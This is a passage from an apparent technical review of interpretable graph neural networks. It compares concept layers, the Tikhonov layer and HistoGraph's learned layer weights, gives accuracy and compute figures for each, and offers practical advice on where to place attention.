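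On the node-labelling tasks, concepts from later layers generally predicted the labels better, which Magister and Liò attribute to those layers' larger receptive fields. A concept in a deep layer therefore represents a kind of neighbourhood and doesn't trace the prediction to one node's input. Magister and Liò also warn that repeated softmax steps can lose information and weaken gradients, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

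### The Tikhonov layer

Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, put the complicated part of the model in a separate GNN, the Q-network. It runs over the full graph and gives each node a positive number q_i. A single layer then replaces the node features x with the values z that minimise

Σ_i q_i (x_i − z_i)² + zᵀ p(L) z

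L is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges, and p is a learned polynomial. A large q_i keeps node i close to its own feature, and a small q_i lets the graph determine its value. For example, if two joined nodes have features 6 and 0, q₁ is very large, and p(λ) is close to λ/2, the second node's new value is 6/(1 + 2q₂). This is 0.29 when q₂ is 10 and 5.88 when q₂ is 0.01.

Tremblay and colleagues tested the layer on five synthetic tasks. It counted green nodes with 100% accuracy on the ordinary Colors graphs. On a task that asks whether a graph contains a triangle, it averaged 95% accuracy, and the run with the lowest validation loss reached 99.4%. Its average error in predicting a graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes, was 1.20, compared with about 1.6 for the best deep GNN and 1.05 for the best transformer. Because none of the tasks uses a real dataset,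 any loss of accuracy on real graphs remains unknown.

Tremblay and colleagues find z with a solver that takes T steps, each of which needs K multiplications by L, where K is the degree of p. With their usual settings of T = 30 and K = 5, that is up to 150 passes over the edges, compared with one in a standard layer. On the diameter task, the solver always ran for the full 50 steps, or 250 passes. Training needs a second solve for the gradients, and the Q-network adds more computation, with 20 layers in the triangle task. Tremblay and colleagues list how much computation the solver needs on long-distance tasks as a limitation.

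For a fixed p, different values of q provably always produce different layers. The layer is easy to describe, but its settings come from the Q-network, a deep network that remains unexplained. Because the Q-network has access to the whole graph, it may learn shortcuts or encode the label in q. The values can also have opposite meanings in models that are about equally accurate. In the triangle task, one model gave the triangle's nodes large values of q and another gave them small ones, with test accuracies of 99.4% and 99.5%. A reader therefore can't assume that a large q marks an important node.

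### Learning how much to use each layer

HistoGraph, the method that Galron and colleagues propose, avoids choosing one layer. It stores every node's vector from every layer and adds them up with one learned weight per layer:

α_l = c_l / Σ_m c_m

where c_l measures how well layer l's vectors match those of the last layer, averaged over the nodes. Attention between all pairs of nodes then produces the final vectors.

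In a 64-layer network trained on IMDB-B, a set of graphs linking actors who appeared in the same films, the largest weights went to roughly the first six layers and the last one, so early vectors remained useful even at that depth. On Cora, the accuracy of a plain GCN fell from 81.1% with two layers to 28.7% with 64, while with HistoGraph it fell only from 81.3% to 77.5%. HistoGraph added only 0.2 points at two layers, so it mainly limits the accuracy lost as layers are added.

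The layer weights don't show which nodes mattered, and their sizes can be misleading. Because the scores c_l can be negative, normalizing them can produce large weights. For example, scores of 2, −1.9 and 0 give weights of 20, −19 and 0. If the first two layers hold similar vectors, their contributions largely cancel despite these weights.

The ablations use the PROTEINS dataset, where HistoGraph reached 97.8% accuracy and the next-best method 81.2%. Accuracy fell to 74.5% without the division by the sum, 78.6% without attention over layers and 80.8% without attention over nodes. Equal layer weights gave 70.1%, and random attention 80.1%. The gain of almost 17 points disappears whichever component is missing, which would make every component essential. This is odd, and gains on other datasets were much smaller (85.9% against 85.4% on NCI1), so the result needs replication before anyone relies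 on it.

The extra computation is modest on small graphs. With 32 layers on one set of molecules, prediction took 3.2 milliseconds instead of 2.1, and a training epoch took 60 seconds instead of 41. Galron and colleagues recommend the method only for small and medium-sized graphs, because its last step compares all pairs of nodes.

### Matching the placement to the need

When raw features suffice, scoring and applying attention at the input takes the least computation and need not reduce accuracy. Knyazev and colleagues also preferred it in such cases. A simple check is to train a network that ignores the edges. If it is as accurate as a GNN, context from neighboring nodes adds little.

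When an explanation must identify a specific structure, a shallow GNN can compute the attention scores and apply them to the input graph. One layer is enough to recognise a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. Each further layer adds computation and makes it easier for the selection of nodes or edges to encode the answer itself. Attention on deep features is reasonable if a neighbourhood is a precise enough explanation or if no explanation is needed.

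For large graphs, the main concern is to avoid comparing all pairs of nodes. If the task is to label the whole graph, pooling at the input with a lightweight scorer saves the most computation. If every node needs its own label, the network can't drop nodes, so edge attention over a few layers is usually more practical.

A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if someone will act on the explanation, such as a chemist deciding which atoms to replace in a drug. Training the same model with and without the restriction, as Tomczyk and colleagues did, shows how large the loss is. If it is a point or two, the restricted model is probably the better choice. A loss of 30 points means the prediction depends on context that the restricted explanation would leave out, and the chemist needs to know which surrounding atoms supplied that context.
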